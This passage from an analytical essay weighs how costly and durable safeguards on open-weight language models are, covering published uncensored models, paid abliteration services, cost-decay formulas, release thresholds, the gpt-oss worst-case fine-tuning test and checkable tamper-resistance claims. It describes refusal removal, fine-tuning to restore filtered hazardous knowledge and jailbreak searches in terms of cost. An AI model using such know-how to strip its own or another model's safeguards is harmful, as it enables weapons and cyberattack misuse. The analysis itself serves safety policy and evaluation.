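Rathi and Radford acknowledge that information with both good and bad uses is hard to filter well. They suggest that the developer of a closed model could offer a filtered version to the public and the full version to trusted users. This works only while the full model's weights stay private.

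## How the cost barrier weakens after release

The cost of removing a safeguard, as measured on release day, can overstate how many people the safeguard will stop and for how long. Only the first attacker has to pay it, because they can publish the altered weights for others to download. The cost also falls over time as chips get cheaper, attack methods improve and software automates work that used to need an expert.

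### One attacker pays and the rest download

Suppose 1,000 people want a model without its safeguards, and removing them costs $50,000. If each person had to do the work separately, almost all of them would give up. But if one of them pays and uploads the result, the other 999 only need to download it, and the average cost falls to $50. To prevent this, removal has to cost more than the best-funded person willing to publish the result can spend, and the budget of a typical misuser hardly matters. Attackers who keep the altered model to themselves, as a state or a criminal group might, don't lower the cost for anyone else.

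People routinely publish models with their refusals removed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It lists 3,471 original models whose safety behaviour someone had deliberately removed, and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on home computers. These numbers are approximate because they count repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, and because an AI classifier sorted the search results without a human check. Many of the models are small; 41 percent of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

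More capable models get the same treatment. Hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the refusals edited out have appeared since its release, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

People who can't run a large model themselves can pay for access to an altered one. On 31 August 2026 Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, launched a service based on GLM-5.3 with many of the usual safeguards removed (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). Z.AI had published the weights at most about two weeks earlier. Plans start at $20 a month, according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would spend $1,200 on removing GLM-5.3's refusals, which would pay for five years of the service at that price. By October the company had launched a cheaper version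 (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*).

Another company, Venice.ai, commissioned an established maker of altered models to modify a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of the modified model on Hugging Face. Venice charges 20 cents per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models.

Paid services bring back some of the control a developer gives up by publishing weights. The operator can keep logs and ban customers, and a court can order it to stop.

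### Would anyone publish restored knowledge?

Almost all of this evidence is about refusals. 10a Labs searched for models whose refusal behaviour someone had removed, so its counts don't measure how often people restore knowledge that a developer filtered out. There are reasons to expect restoring knowledge to be rarer than removing refusals.

An attacker needs hazardous data to retrain the model, and O'Brien and colleagues expect this to be the main obstacle. But the retrained weights contain what the model learned from the data, so anyone who downloads them benefits from that data without needing a copy. Scarce data therefore makes only the first success harder.

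A better reason to expect safeguards against biological weapons to outlast refusals is that fewer people would try to remove them and publish the result. Suppose each willing person has a 1 percent chance per year of succeeding and publishing, independently of the others. With 1,000 such people, the chance that nobody publishes within a year is about 1 in 23,000. With ten, it is 90 percent, and 74 percent over three years. For refusals, the larger group is realistic, since 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers of altered models. People want models that don't refuse for many ordinary reasons, including fiction and role-play. Far fewer are likely to want to publish a model trained to help with biological weapons, and they would risk prosecution.

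Someone who publishes a retrained model may not intend any harm. A filtered model would be poor at virology, so a university laboratory might train it on virology papers to make a better research assistant, then share the result, as academics often do. Much of that text could be the same text an attacker would use.

Hosting platforms can also slow the spread of altered models. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the sharpest increase in the supply of altered models, and 10a Labs links it to the growth of Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with one command. If convenience matters that much, making altered models harder to find should deter some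 users. Three accounts published 52 percent of the repackaged copies, so a platform could affect much of the supply by acting against a few accounts.

Casper and colleagues point out that removing a model from a website doesn't delete existing copies. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 repackaged models. 10a Labs reports that copies are still circulating but doesn't count them.

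Platforms also have to recognise what they are hosting. People who upload models without refusals usually label them as such, which is why a keyword search could find so many. A model retrained on hazardous biology could have any name, and someone serious about building a weapon would probably search beyond the main sites.

Knowledge filtered out of a model's training data may stay out of circulation much longer than refusal training lasts. But much of that protection would exist because few people are willing to publish that knowledge, which has little to do with a removal cost measured in a laboratory.

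### How fast the cost falls

Even if nobody publishes an altered version, making one gets cheaper. If costs fall by a factor of g each year, a removal cost of C on release day becomes C ÷ gᵀ after T years. To keep removal above an attacker's budget B for that long, a safeguard needs:

C > B × gᵀ

Estimates by the research group Epoch AI suggest two values for g. The computing power a dollar of hardware provides grows by a factor of about 1.4 per year, so g is about 1.4 if only hardware improves. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level by a factor of about 3 per year, and including them raises g to about 4.2 (1.4 × 3).

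For an attacker with $10,000 and a goal of three years' protection, the removal cost on release day would have to exceed:

- 10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000, if only hardware improves
- 10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $740,000, if algorithms also improve at the estimated rate

By the same formula, making removal ten times as expensive adds 6.8 years of protection when g is 1.4, but only 1.6 years when g is 4.2.

Falling costs weaken even a perfect safeguard, one that costs as much to remove as retraining the model. Retraining the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example costs about $8.75 million. That cost would drop below $100,000 in a little over three years at the faster rate, or in about 13 years with hardware progress alone.

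### Do better training methods help attackers?

The difference between $27,000 and $740,000 depends on whether progress in training new models also makes it cheaper to attack old ones. Some of that progress probably doesn't help attackers. The developer of a new model can choose a more efficient design or reach the same performance with fewer parameters, but an attacker who starts from published weights largely inherits the old design and the compute it needs per token. Better training algorithms and data selection can carry over, because they may let the attacker use fewer tokens.

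Attack methods also improve in ways that general trends don't capture. When outside tests showed that defences withstood hundreds of training steps rather than the reported thousands, the known cost of an attack fell with no change in chip prices. Neither 1.4 nor 4.2 is a measured rate for the cost of removing safeguards. For computing costs over several years, 1.4 is a reasonable cautious guess, although chip rental prices can rise during shortages.

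Progress in training affects the cost of the attacker's alternatives more directly. Suppose removing a safeguard costs $100,000, and training a narrower model that would serve the attacker equally well costs $1 million. If the first cost falls by a factor of 1.4 per year and the second by a factor of 4.2, both would be roughly $49,000 after about two years. After that, training the narrower model would be cheaper, and the safeguard would no longer affect the attacker's costs.

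The formula also treats the whole removal cost as falling at one steady rate, which poorly describes the cost of data and labour. If the attacker must spend $20,000 collecting hazardous text, cheaper chips won't reduce that cost. It might stay the same for years and then disappear as soon as someone shares a suitable dataset.

### Does a larger model cost more to unlock?

Each token of fine-tuning takes more computing on a larger model. A simple rule describes how the removal cost might grow:

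C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)ᵏ

Here C₀ is the removal cost for a model with N₀ parameters, and C is the cost for a model with N parameters. If the attack needs the same number of tokens at every model size, k is 1 and the cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The exponent k is below 1 if larger models need fewer tokens and above 1 if they need more.

O'Brien and colleagues' $68 attack on filtered models of about 7 billion parameters fell short, so suppose that removal costs $200 at that size. To protect a model 100 times as large against a $10,000 budget for three years, with only hardware improving, the removal cost has to reach $27,440:

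27,440 = 200 × 100ᵏ

k = log(137.2) ÷ log(100) ≈ 1.07

With g at 4.2, k would have to be about 1.78. A 70-billion-parameter model is only ten times as large as the starting model, so k would have to be 2.14 with hardware progress alone and 3.57 with g at 4.2. The required k also depends heavily on C₀, the cost of removal at 7 billion parameters. If C₀ were $1,300, the earlier estimate for training once on all the filtered text, a k of 0.66 would be enough for the 700-billion-parameter model with hardware progress alone.

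A low k is plausible because larger models learn more from each example and may be able to work out some missing facts from related knowledge.

Discussions of this rule have sometimes assumed that nobody has measured how tamper resistance changes with model size. But Rathi and Radford published measurements in January 2026, and Glarou and Jaggi added more in November. If cost is parameters multiplied by tokens, Glarou and Jaggi's results for models between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters imply these values:

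| Safeguard | k |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.9 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.9 |
| Token filtering | 1.2 |
| DETER | 1.8 |

The researchers used different settings for token filtering and DETER at the largest size. Leaving that size out changes the values only slightly, to 1.1 and 1.9.

Glarou and Jaggi trained larger models on proportionally more text, so their pretraining compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. When developers scale models this way, the compute needed for removal shrinks as a share of pretraining compute whenever k is below 2, which includes a k of 1.8.

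In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, undoing DETER on a 1-billion-parameter model took about 2 cents' worth of computing. With DETER's k of 1.8, that implies a removal cost of only about $2,000 for a 700-billion-parameter model. Extrapolating to a model nearly 700 times as large is very uncertain, but both the 2 cents and the k describe the same safeguard. The same k would appear high enough to meet even the more demanding target if the starting point were $200 at 7 billion parameters, which gives about $800,000 at 700 billion, but the $200 comes from a different safeguard and a different test.

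### When software supplies the skill

Many people who would like to remove a safeguard don't know how. This barrier can fall much faster than the price of computing.

Until late 2025, editing a model's weights to suppress refusals required some understanding of its internals. Then a free tool reduced the job to a single command. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original altered models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before the tool's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of people producing them grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

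The tool may not explain the whole increase. It accounts for just over half of the newer models, which leaves about 155 a month, still well above the old total. Some of those may also have come from the tool, because about a fifth of original models carry no sign of the technique used. Other evidence suggests that removing safeguards has become easy. Mills reports that in May 2026 the *Financial Times* and the AI safety group Alice used such tools to strip them from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes.

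A tool like this automates one known attack. AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on a computer, could help with attacks that no existing tool automates. They can write the training code, find errors, try different settings and test the result. AI companies want agents to automate AI research, and fine-tuning a model is a routine part of that work.

Suppose an attack needs $175 of computing and three weeks of an engineer's time, which costs $12,000. If an agent could do the engineer's work for $300, the total would drop from $12,175 to $475. Hardware progress alone would take almost ten years to reduce the cost that much. These figures are illustrative, and the cost studies discussed above didn't measure how much an agent saves. An agent might make mistakes that an experienced engineer would avoid, and failed runs would add to the cost.

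An open-weight agent with its refusals removed would help attackers unlock other models, so each capable model that loses its refusals could make the next one cheaper to unlock.

Agents would probably help less with restoring hazardous knowledge. They can collect and sort public papers, but choosing the right material may require the expertise the attacker is trying to give the model.

### Buying time

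A tamper-resistant safeguard that will eventually fail can still be useful if it delays misuse until the world is better prepared. The delay lasts until someone publishes a copy with the safeguard removed, the attacker can afford to remove it, or another developer releases an equally capable model without such a safeguard.

A competing model without the safeguard could be released long before the cost of removing the safeguard has fallen much. If one developer filters its training data and a rival doesn't, the filtering delays attackers only until the rival releases a comparable model. Persuading other developers to adopt a safeguard takes time, and the cost of removing it keeps falling in the meantime.

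Once the delay ends, the harmful capability stays available permanently, so the delay is most valuable if defenders use the time to make that capability less dangerous.

Cybersecurity is an example, although there the delay came from keeping a model's weights private. Anthropic initially gave only limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. According to Fasano and colleagues, trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Less than five months after Anthropic announced the model, GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone who downloaded it. The benefit of the head start depends on how many of those vulnerabilities developers had fixed by then, and how many users had installed the fixes.

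Z.AI also gained a little time by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That may be enough time to fix a few urgent flaws, but many organisations take longer than two weeks to install an update.

Biological defences are likely to take longer than software patches. The forum post *thoughts on governing catastrophic ai misuse risk* recommends starting with the physical steps needed to cause harm, such as DNA synthesis and access to specialised equipment and controlled materials. Controls on these steps depend much less on the robustness of a model's safeguards, so they could keep working after the safeguards fail. A safeguard that delays misuse only postpones the danger unless such defences are built in the meantime. For example, if governments use a three-year delay to require DNA suppliers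 to screen their orders, attackers will face a new obstacle when the delay ends.

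## Cost thresholds that could change a release decision

Raising the cost of removing a safeguard reduces harm only if it stops someone who would otherwise have misused the model. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore needs to know which attackers a given cost would stop, and whether stopping them would be enough to justify release. The decision might change at five levels of cost.

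### Five possible thresholds

The lowest useful threshold is a cost high enough to stop people who would misuse a model if it took ten minutes but won't spend a week learning how to modify one. This assumes that they don't download a copy someone else has altered. Refusal training no longer meets this threshold, because a free tool can remove refusals with one command. Defences against fine-tuning don't help much either, because an attacker can skip the fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests defences such as TAR against two attacks that involve no training: editing refusals out of the weights and supplying the beginning of the model's answer. The success rate was 16 to 97 percent, compared with less than 10 percent without either attack. Pretraining filtering probably does meet the threshold, since undoing it takes a collection of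 technical papers and some skill in training models.

A more demanding threshold is the budget of a class of attacker, such as $1 million for a well-funded criminal group. A safeguard that costs more than this to remove stops everyone in the class and everyone poorer, provided the developer has estimated the budget correctly and nobody richer publishes an unlocked copy. None of the experiments described so far shows that any safeguard would cost even $100,000 to remove. Filtering may stop attackers who have only a few thousand dollars, because good data is expensive to collect, but nobody has measured this.

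The developer can also compare the cost of removing a safeguard with the cost of the attacker's cheapest alternative. Once removal costs more than the alternative, strengthening the safeguard further achieves nothing. This threshold depends on which other models are available. GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.AI, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. For anything GLM-5.2 can do, the attacker pays only to run the model, so even a weak safeguard on an equally capable new model meets the threshold.

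This threshold is much harder to meet for a model that leads all other open models in a dangerous skill, and no known safeguard clearly meets it in that case. Such a lead may not last long, though. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The comparison also has to cover the harmful task itself, because two models with similar overall scores can differ greatly in how well they write a cyberattack.

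A still higher threshold is an attack that needs enough computing for a cloud provider or regulator to notice it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the chip assumptions used earlier, that much computing takes 6.9 million GPU-hours and costs about $14 million. Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's refusals took about 2,200 GPU-hours, some 3,000 times less.

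A cloud company might notice a smaller job, but it would need to know what the customer was training. A job of 10²³ FLOP, for example, would occupy 100 chips for about a month and cost $139,000, and many ordinary start-ups rent that much. This threshold also assumes that attackers rent all their chips from one provider. Its advantage is that someone could stop the attack while it is under way. It might deter criminals, but not a state with its own data centre. No known safeguard forces an attacker to use this much computing.

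The highest threshold is the cost of retraining the model. A safeguard at this level would stop everyone who can't train a comparable model, unless a smaller or narrower model would serve the attacker as well. No safeguard for a large language model comes close to this threshold. Even the attack on Shilov and colleagues' very small filtered model used less than 5 percent as many tokens as the model's original training.

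### A rule for giving credit

O'Brien and colleagues point out that the risk from an open-weight model depends partly on the resources and goals of outsiders, which the developer can't control. The developer can still estimate them. A simple rule is to credit a safeguard only with the harm expected from people who could afford to misuse the model without it but can't afford to with it:

credit = expected harm from actors whose budget B satisfies C₀ ≤ B < C₁

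C₀ is the cost of getting the harmful help if the model lacks the safeguard, and C₁ is the cost if the model has it. Expected harm is the chance of misuse multiplied by the damage, counting only harm the model would add. C₀ is rarely zero, because the attacker has to run the model and may have to get past other safeguards. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), for example, puts that model's minimum hardware requirement at 217 GB.

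Suppose a developer is worried about three classes of actor. The figures are invented, and "harm" means the expected harm from each class if it could afford to use the model.

| Actor | Budget | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lone individuals | $1,000 | $20 million |
| Criminal groups | $500,000 | $50 million |
| State programmes | $100 million | $30 million |

Now consider four safeguards, each of which makes misuse a hundred times as expensive:

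| Cost without the safeguard | Cost with it | Who it stops | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $500 | Nobody | $0 |
| $50 | $5,000 | Individuals | $20 million |
| $2,000 | $200,000 | Nobody | $0 |
| $20,000 | $2 million | Criminal groups | $50 million |

Raising the cost of removing a model's safeguards from $5 to $500 doesn't change who can afford it, because everyone can still pay. The same is true of an increase from $2,000 to $200,000, because individuals already couldn't afford it and criminal groups still can. A paper reporting that a new method makes removal a hundred times more expensive therefore hasn't shown that the method would prevent any harm.

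Attackers in the same class don't all have the same budget, so a developer could replace each class's single figure with a range. If people with between $50 and $5,000 to spend account for 30 percent of the harm expected from individuals, the credit in the second row falls from $20 million to $6 million.

The developer also has to cap each cost at the price of any cheaper alternative. Suppose another model offers the same help for $30,000. The safeguard in the last row then raises the attacker's cost only from $20,000 to $30,000. None of the three budgets lies in that range, so the credit drops from $50 million to nothing. The credit also shrinks if a richer attacker might publish an unlocked copy. With a 60 percent chance of this happening immediately, stopping individuals is worth $8 million instead of $20 million.

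Even a large credit may not change the decision. In the second row, the safeguard reduces the expected harm of release from $100 million to $80 million. A developer who expects release to bring $150 million in benefits should publish with or without the safeguard, and one who expects $40 million should not publish in either case. The safeguard changes the decision only when the benefits are between $80 million and $100 million, and that range narrows if the safeguard makes the model worse for honest users.

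Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely, especially the chance of a rare catastrophe. The rule is therefore more useful for refusing credit than for granting it, because a developer can refuse credit just by seeing that no important class of attacker has a budget between the two costs.

### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers who test for misuse currently give little or no credit to safeguards that are cheap to remove. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest example, OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. The researchers assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a seven-figure computing budget but lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training system to train the model further, which brought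 refusals close to zero while preserving general ability. They also trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

OpenAI tested whether these versions would reach "High", a danger level in its safety framework. For biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model of its own that it had judged to be below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models.

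The biology version beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, one of the Chinese models, with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Training the model on 264 practice hacking challenges barely raised its score on professional-level challenges, and the score stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which more hacking practice didn't fix.

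OpenAI published the weights after its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company had also found that on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well.

This assessment gave no weight to the refusal training but some to the pretraining filter. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and roughly halved several biology datasets, and the researchers didn't restore the removed text. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring it might have made the model more dangerous. They also found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way, so the filtering may not have kept much knowledge from the model.

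A safeguard that survived an attack of this kind would automatically get credit, because the tested model would remain less dangerous. OpenAI's approach therefore sets a threshold at the imagined attacker's budget. A safeguard gets full credit if a seven-figure attack can't remove it, and none if removing it costs $50,000.

METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the test under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. One recommendation was to explain what would make a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close gpt-oss came to those thresholds, or how much protection a more dangerous model would have needed. METR also notes that the test didn't cover better-funded attackers, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model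 and then publishes the new weights for others to develop further.

### Inkling and GLM-5.3

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, took a similar approach with Inkling, a model it released in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, external testing by four organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. The company asked mainly whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and concluded that it probably would not. It also considered whether features such as image and audio handling or ease of customisation could make harmful abilities easier to use. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing.

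Wallace and colleagues point out that when a model is compared only with its predecessors, a series of small capability increases can lead to a dangerous model without any single release looking like a big step. Under the decision rule, each release lowers the cost of the attacker's cheapest alternative, and the next developer can then cite that low cost as a reason to publish. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

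For GLM-5.3, the comparison with existing models was less reassuring. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4. Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, scored 32.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The month before, American and British government institutes had jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average.

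Z.AI responded by delaying the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. But it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release, as Axios reports in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The licence adds little protection. It requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

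OpenAI and Thinking Machines judged that their models were not especially dangerous, so they could release them without durable safeguards. A durable safeguard would have been most valuable for a model like GLM-5.3, but its refusals are so cheap to remove that they should count for almost nothing under the decision rule.

### When giving no credit is too strict

Giving a safeguard no credit is right for refusal training, which costs little to remove and which many people are eager to strip out so they can publish the modified model. It is also a sensible default when nobody has seriously tried to break the safeguard. A developer that wrongly gives no credit can still publish the weights later, but it can't take them back if it publishes them after giving too much.

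The case is less clear for hazardous biology. OpenAI's High level concerns help for novices, but its test assumed an attacker with expert staff and more than a million dollars. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of the training data took more expertise than a novice would have, so the test result is an upper limit on what novices could achieve. It would be a realistic estimate only if someone with those resources trained the model and gave it to novices. People routinely share models with refusals removed, but they may share models trained for hazardous biology much less often.

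Suppose that filtering a model's pretraining data makes it cost $30,000 to restore its knowledge of hazardous biology, mostly for data and labour. Under a release test that requires a cost of at least $1 million, the filtered model would fare no better than an unfiltered one. Yet the filter could prevent much of the expected harm if most of that harm comes from individuals with less than $30,000 and few people are willing to publish a restored model. A developer facing this test might withhold a useful model or, more likely, not bother with the filter. Developers have to choose filtering before pretraining, so they need to know by then whether it will count in the release decision.

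The same developer would need good evidence for the $30,000 figure, and one failed attack isn't enough. Early claims about tamper resistance have often proved too optimistic. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance once researchers account for how each model's weights are scaled, though their experiment was too small to establish this. A cautious developer could count some of the claimed resistance by using the lowest removal cost it considers plausible instead of its best estimate.

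Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI write that, if progress continues, even small open-weight models may reach High capability. They think safe releases will then probably require new approaches, such as methods that prevent users from training a model for certain tasks. A developer that relied on those methods would have to count the protection they provide when assessing the risk of a release.

### Legal lines based on training compute

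Lawmakers have already used amounts and fractions of training compute to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Under EU guidelines that are not legally binding, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the legal duties of a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission says it set this threshold high so that most companies could fine-tune models without taking on those duties. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its changes and new training data.

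According to the law firm Slaughter and May, if the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

The EU line doesn't measure how hard a safeguard is to remove, since a company could cross it while leaving every safeguard intact. If GLM-5.3 cost about $9.5 million to pretrain, as estimated earlier, a third of that would be about $3.2 million, more than 700 times what Anthropic spent on removing the model's refusals. Lawyers at Technology's Legal Edge have seen fine-tuning on fairly small datasets quickly and materially change a model's capabilities. A company could therefore remove every safeguard and stay far below the line.

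California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set a similar threshold for a different reason. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Until 2027, a fine-tuned version would count as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. An earlier draft apparently set the fine-tuning threshold at a quarter of the original model's training compute, judging by thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

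Below that threshold, the altered copy remained a derivative of the original. The bill prohibited making either model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm, as the law firm Foley (2024) explains. This would have given the original developer a reason to worry about cheap tampering. But the bill set no minimum cost for removing safeguards, and the threshold only determined when a modified version became a separate model with its own developer.

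At the prices used earlier, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $42 million. If lawmakers made either threshold the minimum cost of removing a safeguard, no known safeguard would meet it. They would also have to specify which attacks count and how much harmful ability an attacker must recover, neither of which was necessary for the EU guidelines or the bill.

### Would a high threshold stop open release?

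A minimum removal cost of, say, $1 million would protect the public from many attackers if developers could meet it. They currently can't, so applying it to every open-weight model would end open release. Supporters of open weights think this would be a serious loss. In an industry letter, Microsoft (2026) and other companies argue that open-weight models make advanced AI more accessible and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Brookings calls policies that impede the development of these models the greatest single threat to American leadership in AI.

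Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open-weight models are Chinese and would keep spreading if American developers withdrew. The United States would then have less influence over the safety of the world's open models and less credibility in negotiating standards with China.

A cost threshold is easiest to justify if it applies only to models that would be dangerous without their safeguards. Anthropic opposes a ban on open weights but wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In a July 2026 statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for using tests to determine whether open models pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce it. He rejected the claim in the industry letter that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model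 might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

Critics doubt that such conditions would stay narrow. Masnick (2026) argues in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open-weight models good, and points out that the company has never released one. A regulator could gradually lower the danger level at which the threshold applies until it covered most useful models.

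Of the three releases described above, a narrow American threshold would have allowed gpt-oss and Inkling, since their developers found no serious added danger. It might have blocked GLM-5.3, but Z.AI is a Chinese company and could have published the weights anyway. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

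Without an international agreement, a threshold would mostly give defenders more time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the gap between closed and open models as a chance for defenders to prepare while only closed systems have the most advanced hacking capabilities. Hedlin cites an AISI estimate that this gap is four to seven months. If an American developer withheld the leading open-weight model, the delay would last until a rival released an equally capable one, which might take less time than that.

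*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which developers release models in stages and make them more open as they demonstrate safety. A government could also reward durable safeguards instead of requiring them. Hedlin suggests that the United States promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. If the cost of removing safeguards were one of those standards, developers would have a reason to raise it, and those who fell short could still release their models.

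## Testing a cost claim by attacking the model

If a developer announces that removing a model's safeguard costs at least $1 million, one attacker who removes it for $300 refutes the claim and shows that the cost is at most $300. Failed attacks, however, cannot establish a minimum cost. If a thousand attackers each spend $1 million and fail, they have shown only that those attacks fail at that budget, and someone may still find one that works for $300.

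Failed attacks are still evidence, but their weight depends on how the testers chose them. Suppose a tester picks settings at random from a stated range, and each attempt has the same unknown chance of success. If 40 attempts fail, the tester can be 95 percent confident that this chance is below about 7 percent. At $10 per attempt, an attacker picking from the same range would then spend at least about $140, on average, before succeeding.

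Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, apply a fuller version of this calculation to jailbreaks of closed models. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and counted those that worked on more than 75 percent of requests in at least one dangerous field. They found 63 for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. If every combination failed on a model, they give a statistical lower limit on the cost.

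That limit applies only to random search. When experts put together 500 combinations, 385 worked on Grok 4.5, about 12 times the success rate of random search, and 231 worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 26 times the rate. A limit calculated from random failures can therefore be much too high for someone who knows what to try, and it doesn't apply to methods outside the range.

The same confusion can arise in theory. Some defences try to slow harmful training by changing how the model's error responds to changes in its weights, and they rely on a formula for the minimum progress that training must make. Nguyen, Le and colleagues point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) that training can still go much faster than this minimum, even when the minimum is low.

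### What a checkable claim contains

Nobody can test the statement "removal costs at least X" until its author says what would refute it. The definition of removal cost already requires a recovery threshold and an attack family. For a model trained to keep its goals limited, the threshold might be the share of bounded tasks on which it takes access it was not given. A checkable claim also has to state:

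- the search budget, meaning how many settings and repeat runs the attacker can try
- the data the attacker has
- how much general ability the model must keep after the attack
- the cost, in both FLOP and dollars
- how confident the author is, and on what basis
- the date when the claim expires

The expiry date is necessary because removal gets cheaper over time. As the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out, this is partly because AI models can help attackers with the engineering. The date stops a developer from citing an old figure to justify the next release, though it doesn't undo an earlier one.

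The dollar figure needs a list of the costs it includes, because adding the price of data can reverse the ranking of two safeguards, as in the earlier example. *GAUGE* (2026) shows the same reversal for two encryption schemes, AES-192 and ML-KEM-768. AES-192 is harder to break if only the attacker's computing time counts, but ML-KEM-768 is harder once a unit of memory costs more than 4.5 percent as much as a unit of time.

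Authors also tend to leave out what the attacker already knows. *Fool's Gold* (2026) takes this into account. Its defence makes a model give false technical details after someone strips out its refusals. The main claim covers attackers who have full access to the weights but depend on the model for technical details, not those who can get correct details elsewhere. The paper also measures how much checking helps. On one model, an attacker who could verify every critical detail across 64 sampled answers could assemble a fully correct procedure for 41.7 percent of the prompts. From this information, a developer can tell which attackers the defence might stop.

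Most claims are much vaguer. The published abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* states that adversaries cannot remove TAR's safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". The table gives a testable version of the biology part of that claim. The threshold comes from later outside tests, and the costs assume 33,000 tokens per step and $2 per GPU-hour, as before.

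| Part of the claim | TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|
| Recovery threshold | 60% on WMDP-Bio, where the undefended model scores 70.5% |
| Attack family | Fine-tuning of all the weights, at learning rates close to those simulated in TAR's training |
| Search budget | Up to 26 attacks of 500 steps |
| Attacker's data | Public biology text |
| General ability afterwards | Not stated |
| Cost | 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about $1, per attack; 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about $29, for all 26 |
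| Confidence | No figure, because the researchers chose the settings by hand |
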